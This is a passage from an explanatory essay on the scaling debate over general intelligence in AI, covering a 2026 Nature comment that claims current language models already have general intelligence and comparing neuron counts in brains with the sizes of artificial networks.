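Supporters of scaling can answer more simply that their laws describe loss, which is a quantity because the total loss on two passages is the sum of the losses on each. They also don't need to measure intelligence to say that a system has passed a threshold, such as outperforming people at most paid work. The objection therefore undermines Altman's formula but doesn't show that larger networks will fall short.

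### Critics who think the goal has been reached

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current language models already have general intelligence, so no missing part needs to be found. They made the argument in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Johnson summarizes for the university. By general intelligence they mean broad ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.

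They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything. They set out three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and conversation, and the second is expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judge that leading models have passed the first two levels.

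They respond to the critics' objection that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models lack bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. This example is a weaker reply to LeCun, because Hawking had grown up moving through the world before he became paralysed.

The comment relies on performance, so it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Block or Chollet that how a system produces its answers matters. It also leaves open how the models came to perform so well. If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence came from larger networks together with better text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so adding nodes was only part of the cause.

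### What brains suggest about size

People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and supporters of scaling sometimes argue that evolution produced it by enlarging an ape's brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues supplied much of the evidence. To estimate the number of neurons in a brain, they dissolve the tissue into a uniform liquid, stain the cell nuclei to identify the neurons, and count a sample. In 2009 they reported an average of 86 billion neurons in four human brains, about as many as they would expect in a primate brain of that size.

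The human brain has more neurons for its weight than most mammals' brains would, but this is typical of primates. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, compared with only about 11 times in primates. A rodent with 86 billion neurons, roughly the human number, would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. The human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a gorilla's, and in Herculano-Houzel's counts it looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

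Other large animals make the picture more complicated.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | about 37 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but almost 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. If neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer, are what matter, people rank well above elephants but below pilot whales. The whale figure comes from a different method, which gives about 20 billion cortical neurons for people, and Herculano-Houzel doubts that whales have so many. The elephant figures come from a single animal.

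Among primates, whose brains share a basic plan, ability seems to rise with the number of neurons, but that number is an unreliable guide across groups whose brains have different plans. Size can be an unreliable guide for networks too. Chinchilla and Gopher show that training can matter more than size, even when the design is similar. Training also matters for people, since *Homo sapiens* had brains of about the present size long before anyone invented writing or algebra. Neuron counts also don't show how neurons connect, so they cannot rule out a change in wiring that helped make people intelligent.

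A neuron is also more complex than a node. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies one formula, while a neuron receives thousands of signals on branching fibres called dendrites, and their effect depends on where and when they arrive. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found that dendrites in human cortex respond most strongly to a medium-sized input and less to a larger one. In their model, this lets a single neuron compute exclusive-or, which no single node can do. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to do it well.

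Comparisons of size therefore depend on what one counts. GPT-3 had about 4.7 million nodes in its main hidden layers, so the brain has some 18,000 times as many neurons. But the brain's connections, commonly estimated at 100 trillion, are only about 570 times as numerous as GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Sutskever says that matching the way people learn, as he plans to do, could be harder than he hopes if human neurons do more computing than researchers think.
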